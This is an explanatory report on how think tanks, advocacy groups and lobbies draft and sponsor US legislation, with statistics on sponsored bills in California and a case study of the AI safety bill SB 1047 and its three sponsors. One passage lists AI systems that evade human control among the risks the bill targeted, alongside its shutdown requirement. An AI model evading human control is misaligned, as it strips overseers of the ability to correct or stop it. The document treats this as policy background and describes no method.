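# How outside research organisations help to write and introduce AI bills

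## What does it mean for an outside organisation to write or sponsor a bill?

A bill is a proposed law that a legislator has put before a legislature. That legislator often did not write it. In the United States, companies, trade unions, charities, think tanks and university institutes regularly bring legislators ideas for laws, and some bring finished text. Many bills on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) started this way, including some of the best-known attempts to regulate the companies that train the most capable models. The groups behind such proposals are outside organisations, meaning that they are not part of the legislature or the government and cannot vote on what they propose.

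Any number of people or groups may help draft a federal bill, but only a Member of Congress may formally introduce it, according to *Introducing a House Bill or Resolution*, a guide by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's own non-partisan research staff. State legislatures work the same way. In California, the member who introduces a bill is called its author, and a committee cannot vote on an outside organisation's draft until it has one. The one alternative in California is the initiative, listed in the California State Senate's *Glossary Of Terms*. Members of the public can put a proposed statute on the statewide ballot if they collect signatures equal to 5 percent of the votes cast for governor at the last election (8 percent for a constitutional amendment). Few research organisations could afford to do that, so most look for an author.

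### From idea to law

California is a useful example because several prominent AI bills began there and its legislature has a name for the outside organisation's role. According to the California Legislative Counsel's *A Guide for Accessing California Legislative Information on the Internet*, the process begins when a senator or Assembly member decides to author a bill. An outside organisation starts months earlier by studying a problem, choosing a remedy and visiting legislators' offices. Lobbyists may write an entire proposed law and then look for a legislator to introduce it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers and lobbyists hustle to write hundreds of bills* (2019).

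The author sends the idea or draft to the Office of the Legislative Counsel, the legislature's own lawyers, who turn it into statutory language. They will rework even a polished draft from an outside organisation. Capitol Weekly's *Legislative Counsel* explains that the houses accept bills and amendments only in "Legislative Counsel form", so that California's statutes stay consistent with one another.

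Once the author introduces the bill, it receives a number and becomes public, and the house must normally wait 30 days before acting on it. If the text is not ready by the deadline for new bills, the author can introduce a "spot bill", which makes trivial changes to some section of the law as a placeholder for the real provisions. This gives an outside organisation extra months to finish drafting.

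The house's rules committee then assigns the bill to a policy committee, and a bill that costs money also goes to an appropriations committee. Outsiders are most visible at this stage, when the author presents the bill, witnesses testify for and against it, and committee staff write an analysis that typically lists the organisations on each side. Groups also send letters of support and opposition. The letters are public records, but CalMatters (2026) reported that even experienced Capitol insiders struggle to obtain them. In February 2026, two Assembly members, one from each party, introduced legislation to make the Legislature post them online.

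Committees and authors may amend a bill several times, and much of the bargaining happens through amendments. An outside organisation can propose or oppose changes, but it has no right to keep its original wording. The legislature can pass a "hostile" amendment, one that the bill's author opposes. A bill that an organisation drafted can therefore become law in a form the organisation would not have written.

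On the floor, most bills need 21 of the 40 votes in the Senate and 41 of the 80 in the Assembly. Bills that spend money or take effect at once usually need 27 and 54. By then an outsider can do little except count votes and try to persuade undecided members. The second house repeats the whole process. If it changes the text, the first house must agree to the changes or send the bill to a conference committee of three members from each house. The governor can then sign the bill, let it become law unsigned, or veto it. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses, so an organisation may still need to persuade the governor after both houses have passed the bill.

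Congress follows a similar path, except that the House of Representatives does not require its members to use its Office of the Legislative Counsel for drafting, though nearly all do. The office works confidentially for members and committees, and its *Welcome to the Office of the Legislative Counsel* tells members of the public with ideas for legislation to contact their representative instead. Its time is limited, and by statute it serves the negotiators of final House–Senate texts first, then committees, then members controlling floor time, and individual members last, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Legislative Counsel* (2014). A junior member who is served last has good reason to welcome an outside draft that is already in decent shape.

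### Two meanings of "sponsor"

In Congress, the sponsor of a bill is the legislator who introduces it. A House bill can have only one sponsor but any number of cosponsors (Oleszek 2023, *Sponsorship and Cosponsorship of House Bills*). Members who introduce a bill as a favour to an interest group can have the words "by request" printed with it to show that they don't necessarily endorse the text.

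California calls the legislator who introduces a bill its author, and colleagues who sign on are coauthors. The State Senate defines a sponsor as whoever "develops a measure and advocates its passage". That can be a legislator, but the word usually refers to an outside group. A bill's sponsor in Sacramento may therefore be a lobbyist, whereas in Washington the sponsor is an elected politician. The term "outside sponsor" avoids this confusion.

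*For California's Powerful, Following the Law Often Means Writing It Yourself*, a 2015 investigation by the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, describes a bill with a legislator as its author and an outside group as its sponsor. Assemblyman Ken Cooley was carrying AB 720, a bill to loosen limits on how many carbon emission allowances a company could hold. The listed sponsor was a manufacturers' association, whose president said it had asked technical and legal experts to draft the language. Cooley said he was "certainly not an energy expert" but believed strongly in the bill's aim.

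Outside sponsors vary widely in how much they do. Shaudi Falamaki Fulp, a former Capitol lobbyist, described drafting the legislation, writing the talking points and lobbying for the bill. A union official described working closely with the bill's author and running a public campaign. Chris Micheli, who writes on California's legislative process, thinks critics exaggerate the sponsor's control. In *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills* (Micheli, 2024), he points out that the author's staff still prepare the committee's background materials, negotiate with opponents, lobby other offices and answer the press.

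KQED's reporting suggests that both descriptions are accurate for some bills, because no rule defines sponsorship. Senator Jerry Hill held a meeting on property taxes for commercial aircraft, and two people present said the airlines had drafted bill language for it. The resulting bill was not labelled as sponsored. Hill used that term only for bills that an interest group controls throughout, including which amendments to accept, and he said he made the decisions on his own bills. Legislators name sponsors voluntarily, on a background form for committee staff, so any count of sponsored bills includes only those that were declared.

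### Public lawyers and private drafts

KQED also found that outside groups can get the legislature's lawyers to draft for them. *Details Fuzzy on Legislative Lawyers Drafting Bills for Influential Groups* describes "unbacked bills", which the Legislative Counsel's attorneys draft before any legislator has committed to introducing them. A lobbyist takes a proposal to a legislator's office, the staff submit it as a drafting request, and the attorneys return a text in proper form. The lobbyist can then offer it to other legislators or keep it for an opportunity late in the session. Members could introduce no more than 40 bills each in a two-year session, but could request any number of drafts. Some staff and lobbyists said that requests went in with little or no involvement from the elected member.

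Most of this account comes from people who would not give their names, and nobody outside the Legislative Counsel's office can say how common the practice was. KQED asked how many unbacked bills the office's attorneys had drafted in the 2013–14 session and how many each member had requested. The office refused to answer, citing exemptions in the state's public records laws, and would not say whether such records existed. It expected to spend $92.7 million that year on legal services for lawmakers, but outsiders cannot tell how much of that went to work for interest groups.

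Staff and lobbyists agreed that the practice helps groups that cannot afford lawyers who know how to write a statute, including many small non-profits. It also helps well-funded lobbies, and Fulp said the best prepared of them order several versions of the same bill.

### Who the outside organisations are

The organisations that bring proposals to legislators differ in what they can offer and who funds them. Think tanks and university centres are both research bodies, since they mainly produce studies. Think tanks write studies and policy analysis for people in government, and get their money from foundation grants, individual gifts and, in many cases, companies. University centres do similar work with the added standing of academic authors, and get their money from the university, research grants and donors. They more often stop at recommendations and leave others to write the statutory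 text.

An advocacy group exists to get a policy adopted. It may do research, but it also supplies the draft amendments, witnesses, allied organisations and callers to legislators' offices that a bill needs as it moves through the legislature. Foundations, individual donors and sometimes dues-paying members fund it. Companies pay for lobbying out of their own revenue. They know their products better than anyone else involved and have an obvious stake in the result.

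Companies also act through trade associations, which publish their own research. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology and communications firms, issued a survey of the year's state AI bills in December 2026. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) presents the survey with a warning about inconsistent state laws and a call for a consistent national approach. A legislative aide could use the survey as a reference but would still need to remember who commissioned it.

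Many organisations working on AI fit two of these descriptions. Engine does research and advocacy for startups. The Future of Privacy Forum is a research body funded partly by technology companies. The Center for AI Safety publishes technical research, while its action fund, a sister organisation, does the lobbying that tax law restricts for charities. Readers can therefore tell little from the label "think tank" or "non-profit" about whether an organisation is also campaigning for the bill it analyses.

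### Why legislators accept the help

Hall and Deardorff (2006) argued in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* that two accounts of lobbying do not fit what lobbyists do. Some political scientists have treated lobbying as an exchange, in which groups give campaign money and legislators give votes. Others have treated it as persuasion, in which lobbyists use what they know about voters or a policy's effects to change legislators' minds.

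Lobbying is hard to explain as an exchange of contributions for votes, because nobody can enforce the deal and the sums look too small. In one careful study, farm groups won votes on the 1985 farm bill by raising their contributions by only about $180. Exchange also cannot explain why congressional offices seek out think tanks and public interest groups that have no campaign money to give and few members to mobilise. Persuasion is not a good explanation either. Lobbyists who wanted to change minds would concentrate on undecided legislators, but studies repeatedly find that they spend most of their time with those who already agree with them.

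Hall and Deardorff's alternative assumes that influencing policy takes effort, that a legislator has limited time, staff and expertise, that she cares about several issues but about some more than others, and that lobbyists are specialists with time for only a few issues. On these assumptions, an allied legislator lacks capacity, which a lobbyist can supply as "a matching grant of policy information, political intelligence, and legislative labor". This help gives her more resources to pursue her goals without changing her preferences.

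Matching a legislator's own effort can increase her office's work on AI more than giving her a fixed amount of help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that her office has 100 staff hours and spends 20 of them on AI. A group gives her ten hours' worth of finished work, such as a speech she was going to give anyway. If she keeps her priorities in proportion, she now has 110 hours to allocate and gives AI 22. AI gains only two of the ten donated hours, and the rest free her staff for other things. Now suppose the group instead contributes an hour for every hour her staff spend on AI. The same 20 staff hours yield 40 hours of work, and because each staff hour on AI now achieves twice as much, she may well move staff over from other issues.

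Hall and Deardorff think most lobbying resembles the second arrangement, because a group can do little without the legislator's own effort and right to act in the chamber. A draft bill fits this description closely, since it is of no use until an office assigns someone to work through it, line up colleagues and prepare for hearings.

The theory predicts that groups will lobby their strongest allies most, uncommitted legislators rarely, and opponents not at all. They should favour allies who can get things done, such as committee leaders and members of the majority party. Legislators should also give access to like-minded research bodies that bring no electoral benefit, because the analysis itself is useful. An organisation with an AI proposal would therefore look for a bill author who already worries about the same problem, preferably one on the relevant committee.

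This help can still do harm. A legislator who takes up a subsidised issue has less time for other issues, and causes without well-staffed organisations behind them get no subsidy. Hall and Deardorff also assume that a legislator can tell whether a group shares her goal, which they consider easy because most groups state their positions in public. This assumption is more convincing for a group's overall goal than for the individual clauses of a bill. Cooley knew what the manufacturers wanted and wanted it too, but he may not have been able to spot a provision that went further than he intended. Hall and Deardorff also allow for persuasion, though they expect it to be relatively uncommon.

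### Why AI bills attract outside help

AI legislation strains legislative offices in the way the theory describes. State lawmakers introduced 1,208 AI-related bills in 2025 and enacted 144, up from 634 introduced and 99 enacted in 2024, according to *2025 State of State AI Policy* by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) counted more than 1,500 bills in the 2026 sessions, across 45 states. These totals are broad and include study commissions and bans on sexual deepfakes. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counted only bills that could affect how private companies develop or deploy AI, and found 210, which is still a lot of specialised text for offices that also handle schools, water and housing.

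Drafting is also technical. California's 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, according to MultiState's *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* (2025). Someone has to choose this threshold, defend it in committee and know which companies it covers.

Congress closed its office of technology advisers in 1995, and Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, wants it to reverse that loss. McDaniel (2026) reported in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off from its most advanced tools* that Senate offices may use chatbots but not the more advanced AI tools at the centre of the debate. Congressional staff and outside advocacy groups increasingly use those chatbots to write bills, and the professionals responsible for getting bills right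 complain of a mess, according to Politico reporting summarised in Raw Story's *Insider warns Congress flooded with 'absolutely terrifying' legislation written by AI* (2026). Chatbots have made a plausible draft easy to produce, but an office that cannot judge whether the draft would work still needs a specialist. The specialists it can reach often work for an organisation that wants the bill to pass.

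## How many bills do outside groups write, and do those bills pass more often?

State legislators in the United States introduce more than 100,000 bills a year, according to Kroeger's *Ghostwriting Legislation* (2026), and in many states the public record does not show who wrote them. California's committee analyses often name the outside sponsor. In *Groups as Lawmakers* (2022), Kroeger used those analyses to count sponsored bills on all subjects from 1993 to 2014. Of the bills introduced, 40 percent had an outside sponsor, as did more than 60 percent of those that became law.

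These two percentages imply that bills with an outside sponsor passed 2.25 times as often as bills without one. For example, if 400 of 1,000 bills have a sponsor and 430 of the 1,000 become law, then 60 percent of the new laws is 258 sponsored bills, or 65 percent of the 400. The other 172 laws come from the 600 unsponsored bills, a rate of 29 percent. The ratio stays the same however many of the 1,000 bills pass. Since Kroeger's figure is "over 60%", the true ratio is a little higher.

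### The journalists' counts

De Sá (2010) had already found much the same for the 2007–08 session in *How lobbyists have taken over the legislative process*, a report for the San Jose Mercury News. In that session, 39 percent of bills and 60 percent of new laws had an outside sponsor. Almost half of the 1,883 sponsored bills passed, compared with about one in five of the 2,982 others. More than 500 of the sponsored bills came from companies and industry trade groups. Only one of the 122 legislators who served in that session refused on principle to introduce any sponsored bills.

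KQED repeated the exercise for 2013–14 and found that only 15 percent of bills had sponsors. Of these, 67 percent became law, compared with 43 percent of all bills. The 43 percent includes the sponsored bills, so about 39 percent of the rest must have become law.

The table also includes a Mercury News update for 2009–10, which the Columbia Journalism Review reported. The last column and KQED's share of new laws are calculated from the published figures.

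| Count | Years | Sponsored share of bills introduced | Sponsored share of new laws | Passage rate, as a multiple of the rate for unsponsored bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kroeger | 1993–2014 | 40% | over 60% | over 2.25 |
| de Sá | 2007–08 | 39% | 60% | about 2.4 |
| Mercury News update | 2009–10 | almost 40% | 50% | about 1.5 |
| KQED | 2013–14 | 15% | about 23% | about 1.7 |

KQED's figure of 15 percent is probably too low. Rosenhall (2013) reported in *Interest groups often write legislation* that committees list sponsors inconsistently, and one legislator's chief of staff told KQED that the Capitol had reacted to the Mercury News series by naming fewer of them. KQED may also have missed some sponsors because it searched 20,214 analyses for variations on the phrase "sponsored by", and some analyses may have identified the sponsor in other words.

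KQED also wrote that 60 percent of sponsored bills had passed in 2007–08, but that figure was the share of new laws that had begun as sponsored bills. Just under half of sponsored bills passed in that session, so the rise to 67 percent in 2013–14 was larger than KQED thought. The rise may only mean that the sponsors still willing to be named in 2013–14 had safer bills.

### Why sponsored bills pass more often

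Sponsored and unsponsored bills differ in many ways besides the sponsor. In the Assembly, for example, sponsored bills were nearly 50% longer on average. Kroeger therefore matched each sponsored bill with similar unsponsored bills, based on the bill's length, how many colleagues had signed on, whether it was local, whether it was an urgency measure and whether its author belonged to the majority party. Sponsored bills still became law about 39 percentage points more often than their matches.

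But many California sponsors are public bodies, such as state agencies and cities. Bills sponsored only by public bodies passed about 40 percentage points more often than similar unsponsored bills. For bills with at least one sponsor from outside government, the advantage was 17 to 21 points, depending on which bills the average covers. The 17 to 21 point advantage is the relevant one for a think tank or an advocacy group, although it also covers bills sponsored by companies, unions and trade associations.

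Even the 17-point difference reflects more than the sponsor's help. Matching balances only the characteristics that the researcher recorded, and those did not include how popular each idea was or how hard its author meant to push it. An organisation that can back only two bills a year will choose proposals that it thinks can pass and look for a legislator with a record of passing bills. Fulp, the former lobbyist whom KQED interviewed, listed "the right legislator" among the things a sponsor needs. Bills chosen this way would have done better than average anyway. The unsponsored group probably contains many placeholders and bills that legislators introduced to make a point, with little hope of enactment.

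The association held when Kroeger allowed separately for the author's experience, the author's distance from the chamber's ideological middle, the bill's subject, and whether any group had registered support or opposition. Kroeger also tested whether the gap could arise because sponsors keep their names off bills they expect to lose. Relabelling a random 15 percent of the failed unsponsored bills as sponsored cut the gap from 44 points to 28, and the gap disappeared only when the share reached 50 percent.

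None of this evidence separates the effect of a bill's text from the effect of the sponsor's campaign for it. An organisation that gave a legislator a draft but did not campaign for the bill would therefore have no reason to expect the same advantage.

Sponsored bills do not always pass. A company that made electronic road flares sponsored a bill requiring the Highway Patrol to switch to them. According to the committee analysis, this would "significantly increase demand" for the sponsor's product, and the bill died in committee. Plumbing manufacturers succeeded with a bill that gave their industry control over testing taps for lead. It became law in 2008 despite an unfavourable analysis and protests from more than 50 health and consumer organisations.

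Success also depends on the politics of the legislature. CalMatters looked at organisations that had taken positions on at least 25 bills in the 2023–24 session, when Democrats held large majorities in both houses. The California Labor Federation got the outcome it wanted 67 percent of the time and the California Chamber of Commerce 44 percent. These rates count bills blocked as well as bills passed, so they aren't comparable with the figures for sponsored bills. They also leave out cases where a group gets a bill changed before it passes or talks a legislator out of introducing one. The League of California Cities, which had a 55 percent rate, does both, according to its legislative director.

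### Letters of support

Almost any organisation can afford to send a committee a letter of support as part of a campaign. In *Can Low-Cost Advocacy Tactics Advance Legislation?*, Cohen, Struthers and colleagues (2024) tested whether such letters are associated with a bill's success. They studied 1,914 Assembly bills from 2001 to 2020 in fields that climate change affects, such as water, energy and farming. About 60 percent of the bills got through committee, and very few of those then failed on the Assembly floor.

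The researchers expected a mixed group of supporters to count for more than the same number of similar ones. They sorted the letter writers into 44 types, such as environmental citizen groups and agricultural trade associations, and calculated an "effective number" of types for each bill:

N = 1 / Σp²

Here p is each type's share of the supporting letters. Suppose a bill receives ten letters, six from conventional energy organisations and one each from four other types. Five types have written, but N is 1 / (0.36 + 4 × 0.01) = 2.5, because one type dominates. The bill's diversity score combines this with the number of letters:

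score = ln(N + 1) × √(S + 1)

S is the number of supporters who had not been major lobbyists in the previous session. A bill exempting small poultry farmers from inspections scored about 7 with 23 letters from a fairly varied group. An energy-efficiency bill needed 51 letters to reach the same score, because its supporters were more alike.

With everything else at its average, a bill's predicted chance of leaving committee rose from about 52 percent at a score of 0 to 84 percent at a score of 7. The difference was larger, 42 percent against 86, when no major lobbyist had written in support, and it disappeared when ten or more had. Lobbying was associated with failure, with bills that weren't lobbied getting through more than 80 percent of the time and those with 50 or more recorded instances of lobbying having almost no chance.

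Lobbying may still be worthwhile. California's lobbying reports don't record which side a lobbyist was on, and a bill that threatens a wealthy industry will attract a lot of opposition. The letters are also hard to interpret, since a widely appealing bill would draw varied supporters and might well pass without their letters. Cohen and colleagues also could not tell how much the groups had coordinated. Still, a small non-profit could gather 23 letters, even though it could never match an industry's lobbying budget.

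### Newcomers and part-time legislatures

Hall and Deardorff's theory that lobbying is a subsidy implies that legislators with the least help of their own should use outside drafts most. Kroeger found that California legislators introduce fewer sponsored bills as they gain experience and replace them with unsponsored ones, but the shift is modest. Assembly members in their third term introduced about 3.4 fewer sponsored bills than in their first, but also about 4.3 fewer unsponsored ones. Chairing a committee, which brings expert staff, was associated with about four more unsponsored bills and fewer than two more sponsored ones.

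The strongest evidence from other states concerns the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group that brings companies and mainly Republican state legislators together to write model bills. Legislators pay $50 a year to belong and companies pay thousands. *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2014) compares a leaked ALEC document, which lists 231 state enactments of its proposals in 1995, with a survey of legislators from the same year.

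States where legislators spent little time on policy enacted far more ALEC bills. The study's model predicted 14 enactments in the state where legislators spent the least time on policy and about two in the state where they spent the most, while the median state had three. Staff, salaries and session length made the most difference where legislators already agreed with ALEC. In the most conservative state, the predicted number of ALEC laws was eleven higher with the worst-resourced kind of legislature than with the best-resourced kind. In the most liberal state it was three higher, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. In ten states with records for individual legislators, junior members without leadership posts were also more likely to propose ALEC bills.

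This fits the subsidy theory well, and campaign money is an unlikely explanation because ALEC makes no political contributions. The evidence is limited, though, because it covers one year and 49 states and relies on ALEC's own list of its successes. Companies paying ALEC for results would have wanted that list to be long.

### Tracing copied bills

Researchers without a leaked list can look for copied wording. *Copy, Paste, Legislate*, a 2019 investigation by USA TODAY, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity, took this approach. The two newspapers used a computer program to compare known model bills with nearly a million bills from all 50 states and Congress. They found that over eight years, legislators had copied at least 10,000 bills almost entirely from model bills. More than 2,100 of these became law.

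The Center also searched for identical phrases in bills from different states, without starting from a known model bill, and found tens of thousands of bills that shared them. Reporters then traced the language in dozens of these bills to its origin.

Both methods undercount the bills that outside groups write. A program that looks for matching text will miss a bill that keeps a model bill's idea but changes the wording, as a state's drafting office may do before the bill is introduced. Comparison with known model bills misses any bill based on a model that the researchers don't have. *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse* reduces that problem for one business lobby by comparing nearly 1,000 of its leaked proposals with state legislation from 1995 to 2013.

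A match doesn't show how the text reached the legislator, either. The newspapers interviewed more than 50 sponsors of copied bills, and 20 said they did not know the source or had written at least part of the bill themselves. One Pennsylvania representative had sponsored 72 such bills but was the main sponsor of only one. Colleagues had asked for support in short memos that didn't include the bill's text or name its author.

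About a fifth of the 10,000 copied bills became law. That rate doesn't show whether copying helps unless it is compared with the rate for other bills in the same legislatures. For ALEC's bills, a researcher named Jackman found that word-for-word copies were more likely to become law than most legislation, according to Nonprofit Quarterly. As in California, copying may not be the cause, since ALEC's bills go first to legislators who already support them.

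### No count for AI bills

Nobody has published a comparable count for AI bills. MultiState and other trackers report how many AI bills legislators introduce and enact, but not how many of them outside organisations wrote. Kroeger's data are little help because they end in 2014 and include few bills about technology (69 of the 8,534 Assembly bills from 2009 to 2014 that Kroeger sorted by subject).

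A researcher could start by reading California's committee analyses of AI bills and searching other states' bills for copied wording. The National Press Foundation's *Tracking Copycat Bills* describes a tool, built by the Center for Public Integrity, that lets users check whether language from one bill has appeared elsewhere. It could find close copies of a published model bill on AI, but not a bill that an organisation drafted once for a single legislator.

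## How did three advocacy groups help to write California's SB 1047?

In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made the developers of the largest AI models test whether those models could help cause a catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month later. Its author was Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, and its outside sponsors were three advocacy groups. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. Encode Justice organises young people to campaign on AI. Economic Security California Action is an affiliate of a national group that wants to spread economic power more widely.

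### The outline came before the sponsors

Wiener planned a bill before he had sponsors for it. On the AI and law podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), he said that startup founders and employees of AI companies had asked him to talk about AI safety, and that he went to a series of dinners and salons with them. They worried that the companies had made only non-binding pledges and wanted to explore legislation. These conversations had begun by March 2023, according to the blog post *Things I Learned Making the SB 1047 Documentary*.

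In September 2023 Wiener introduced SB 294, an "intent bill", which sets out what a law should do and leaves the full legal text for later. His office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation* summarises the proposals. Companies training models above some level of computing power would have to tell the state which dangers they were testing for and what they would do if they found warning signs. They would be liable for harm if they failed to take precautions. Cloud companies would have to check the identity of customers renting enough computing power to train such a model. The state would also create CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and small developers.

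The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that was not one of the three sponsors, had already influenced this outline. Wiener's office had consulted it, and its founder, Paul Christiano, wanted AI companies to have "clear policies for looking for early warning signs of dangerous capabilities". Those policies became the safety protocols at the centre of SB 1047.

Accounts differ on why Wiener published an outline. He said in *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047* (Frazier, Wiener and Patja, 2024) that he published it only to get feedback from companies, investors, academics and activists. He also recalled texting the link to venture capitalists and technology executives and getting almost no response. The documentary maker wrote that Wiener published it to attract co-sponsors.

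The intent bill did lead to sponsors, whether or not that was its original purpose. Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in August 2024 that Wiener had put out the intent bill and then looked for organisations to help turn it into detailed legislation. Wiener contacted the Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Usually the organisation looks for a legislator to author the bill, but this case still fits Hall and Deardorff's subsidy theory because Wiener already wanted the policy.

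### Who wrote what

Calvin said the three groups put "additional technical meat on the bones" of Wiener's intentions. He said that some legislators leave the details to their staff and outside partners, but that Wiener went through them closely to be sure he agreed with them.

Wiener emphasises the sponsors less. He told Frazier and colleagues that the first version of SB 1047 came from his conversations with many people in AI, and that before introducing it his office sent drafts to several people who later opposed it. Some of them replied that it looked reasonable. Wiener rejected the critics' charge, raised by Kevin Frazier, one of the hosts, that he had heard only one side of the safety debate. Quach (2024), in *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts*, described Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, as one of the plan's chief backers.

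None of these accounts attributes particular clauses to particular groups. The best remaining evidence is how the bill changed between the September outline and the March 2024 text, since the sponsors joined in between. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the March text clause by clause. It had an exact computing threshold, dollar figures for the harms it covered, a duty to be able to shut a model down, whistleblower protections and a rule on prices, none of which appear in Wiener's summary of the outline. The Action Fund probably contributed most to the risk provisions, because it was the only sponsor attached to a technical research organisation and Calvin later explained the reasoning behind them in detail.

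CalCompute, a computing cluster, is the part of the bill most closely linked to Economic Security California Action. When Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, the group's press release, *Landmark CA legislation would create 'public cloud' allowing equitable AI access* (2024), put CalCompute ahead of the safety rules. But CalCompute was already in the September outline, and Wiener's office credited the idea to a Stanford proposal for a national research cloud. The supporters' campaign website, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, names a federal pilot project as the inspiration. On this evidence, the group adopted and campaigned for CalCompute but did not invent it.

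The group may have had more to do with the pricing rule. The rule required developers selling access to the largest models, and companies renting out large computing clusters, to publish uniform prices and avoid unlawful discrimination between customers. It had little to do with catastrophes, and it fits the complaint by the group's director, Teri Olle, that "a handful of corporate actors" dominate the AI market.

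Of the three groups, Encode Justice had the least visible influence on the bill's text. Its founder, Sneha Revanur, spoke of "youth input embedded in this landmark bill" but didn't name a provision. The group's visible contribution was a constituency of young people, who would live with the technology longest and could speak for themselves.

### What the bill required

The March text applied to "covered models", meaning those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and any others likely to perform about as well. Before training one, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out the model having certain "hazardous capabilities". These included helping someone make a biological weapon that causes mass casualties, or do at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

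A developer that could rule them out would certify this to the state under penalty of perjury and be exempt from most of the other duties. Any other developer would have to secure the model against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down completely, and follow a written safety and security protocol that set out tests for the model. It would have to run those tests after training, and it could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained that someone could use it to cause one of the listed harms.

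The attorney general could sue for damages or ask a court to order a shutdown, but only after harm or when public safety was in imminent danger. Civil penalties could reach 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. Developers could not stop employees from reporting violations to the attorney general or punish them for doing so.

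Calvin told 80,000 Hours that the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations came from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, as did its three broad types of risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and AI systems that evade human control. The largest publicly known training runs had used about 10^25 operations, so the threshold was meant to cover the next generation of models.

Calvin also described the bill as turning the companies' own promises into law, including those made to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. The White House promises came early enough to influence the drafting. The Seoul summit took place in May 2024, three months after Wiener introduced the bill, so the promises made there could only help supporters defend the text. The same is true of the open letter in which current and former employees of AI companies demanded a right to warn the public.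 The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) opens with a long quotation from that letter, but the letter appeared in June, well after the bill's whistleblower clause.

### Campaigning for the bill

SB 1047 had prominent supporters from its first day. *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, quotes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited researchers in machine learning, as well as a retired Air Force general and a former assistant secretary of defense. It also quotes the founder of a San Francisco computing company, who liked the bill's support for academic research and startups. CalCompute thus gave people with no particular interest in catastrophic risk a reason to endorse the bill.

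At least one endorsement came through a sponsor's personal connections. Elon Musk backed the bill through his link with Hendrycks, according to the documentary maker. Hendrycks was also the safety adviser to Musk's AI company, xAI.

Two of the sponsors' organisations paid for polls. The encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists these alongside a poll by the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill. The Economic Security Project found that 78 percent of registered voters nationwide supported the bill. The Center for AI Safety found that 77 percent of Californians supported a proposal to require safety tests. Both questions described a requirement for companies to add "reasonable safeguards" if tests showed that a system could, for example, shut down the power grid, and neither mentioned any cost. The Chamber told respondents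 that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines and that companies might leave the state. It found 28 percent in favour and 46 percent against.

The wording accounts for much of that gap. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, asked a shorter question and found support rising from about 59 percent in July to 70 percent in late August. Wiener later said that a poll run jointly by supporters and opponents also showed strong support. Californians probably liked the idea of the bill, though few are likely to have known much about it before a pollster described it.

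Calvin spent much of the summer answering criticism. Some opponents said that the bill would send startup founders to prison. He replied that it covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, and that perjury means lying deliberately, not making a mistake. After talking to people who knew the work, he estimated that compliance would cost less than 10% of the cost of training a model. Calvin was campaigning for the bill, which may have influenced his estimate, but the companies were already doing some of the tests.

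### Amendments

The bill attracted little public attention for about three months after its introduction, until people who wanted faster AI development began attacking it on social media. The Senate still passed it by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May 2024 (Economic Security California Action, 2024). Over the summer, investors, technology companies and trade associations campaigned against it, and some opponents attacked the sponsors' donors and beliefs.

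In February, Wiener tried to reassure startups by estimating that a model above the bill's computing threshold would cost $100 million. One criticism was that computing gets cheaper, so the bill would come to cover less expensive models. If the price fell by three quarters, for example, it would cover a model that cost $25 million. In June, Wiener responded by making the $100 million cost a second condition, so that the bill covered only models above both thresholds. The amendments also removed the clause covering smaller models with similar performance, according to AEI's *California's SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape*.

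Wiener made the largest set of changes on 15 August. Anthropic, an AI company that presents itself as focused on safety, had written in July that it could not support the bill without amendments. Among other changes, it asked Wiener to drop the Frontier Model Division, a new state office that would have received developers' reports and issued guidance. Wiener said he was "not wedded to that". Calvin thought it was fair to doubt whether California could find the money and technical staff for the office, noting the state's large budget deficit.

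| When (2024) | Change | Who wanted it |
|---|---|---|
| By June | Developers need be able to shut down only the copies they control | Open-source developers |
| June | A model must cost more than $100 million to train, as well as passing the computing threshold | Startups and critics who spoke for them |
| June | Developers can no longer escape most duties by judging a model safe in advance; outside audits become compulsory from 2028 | Assembly privacy committee |
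| By August | Anyone who spends $10 million or more modifying a covered model becomes responsible for the result | Open-source developers |
| August | No Frontier Model Division | Anthropic; also saved money |
| August | Civil penalties replace criminal ones for false statements to the state | Startups and investors |
| August | "Reasonable care" replaces "reasonable assurance" as the legal standard | Industry critics |
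| August | No lawsuits over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe | Industry, including Anthropic |

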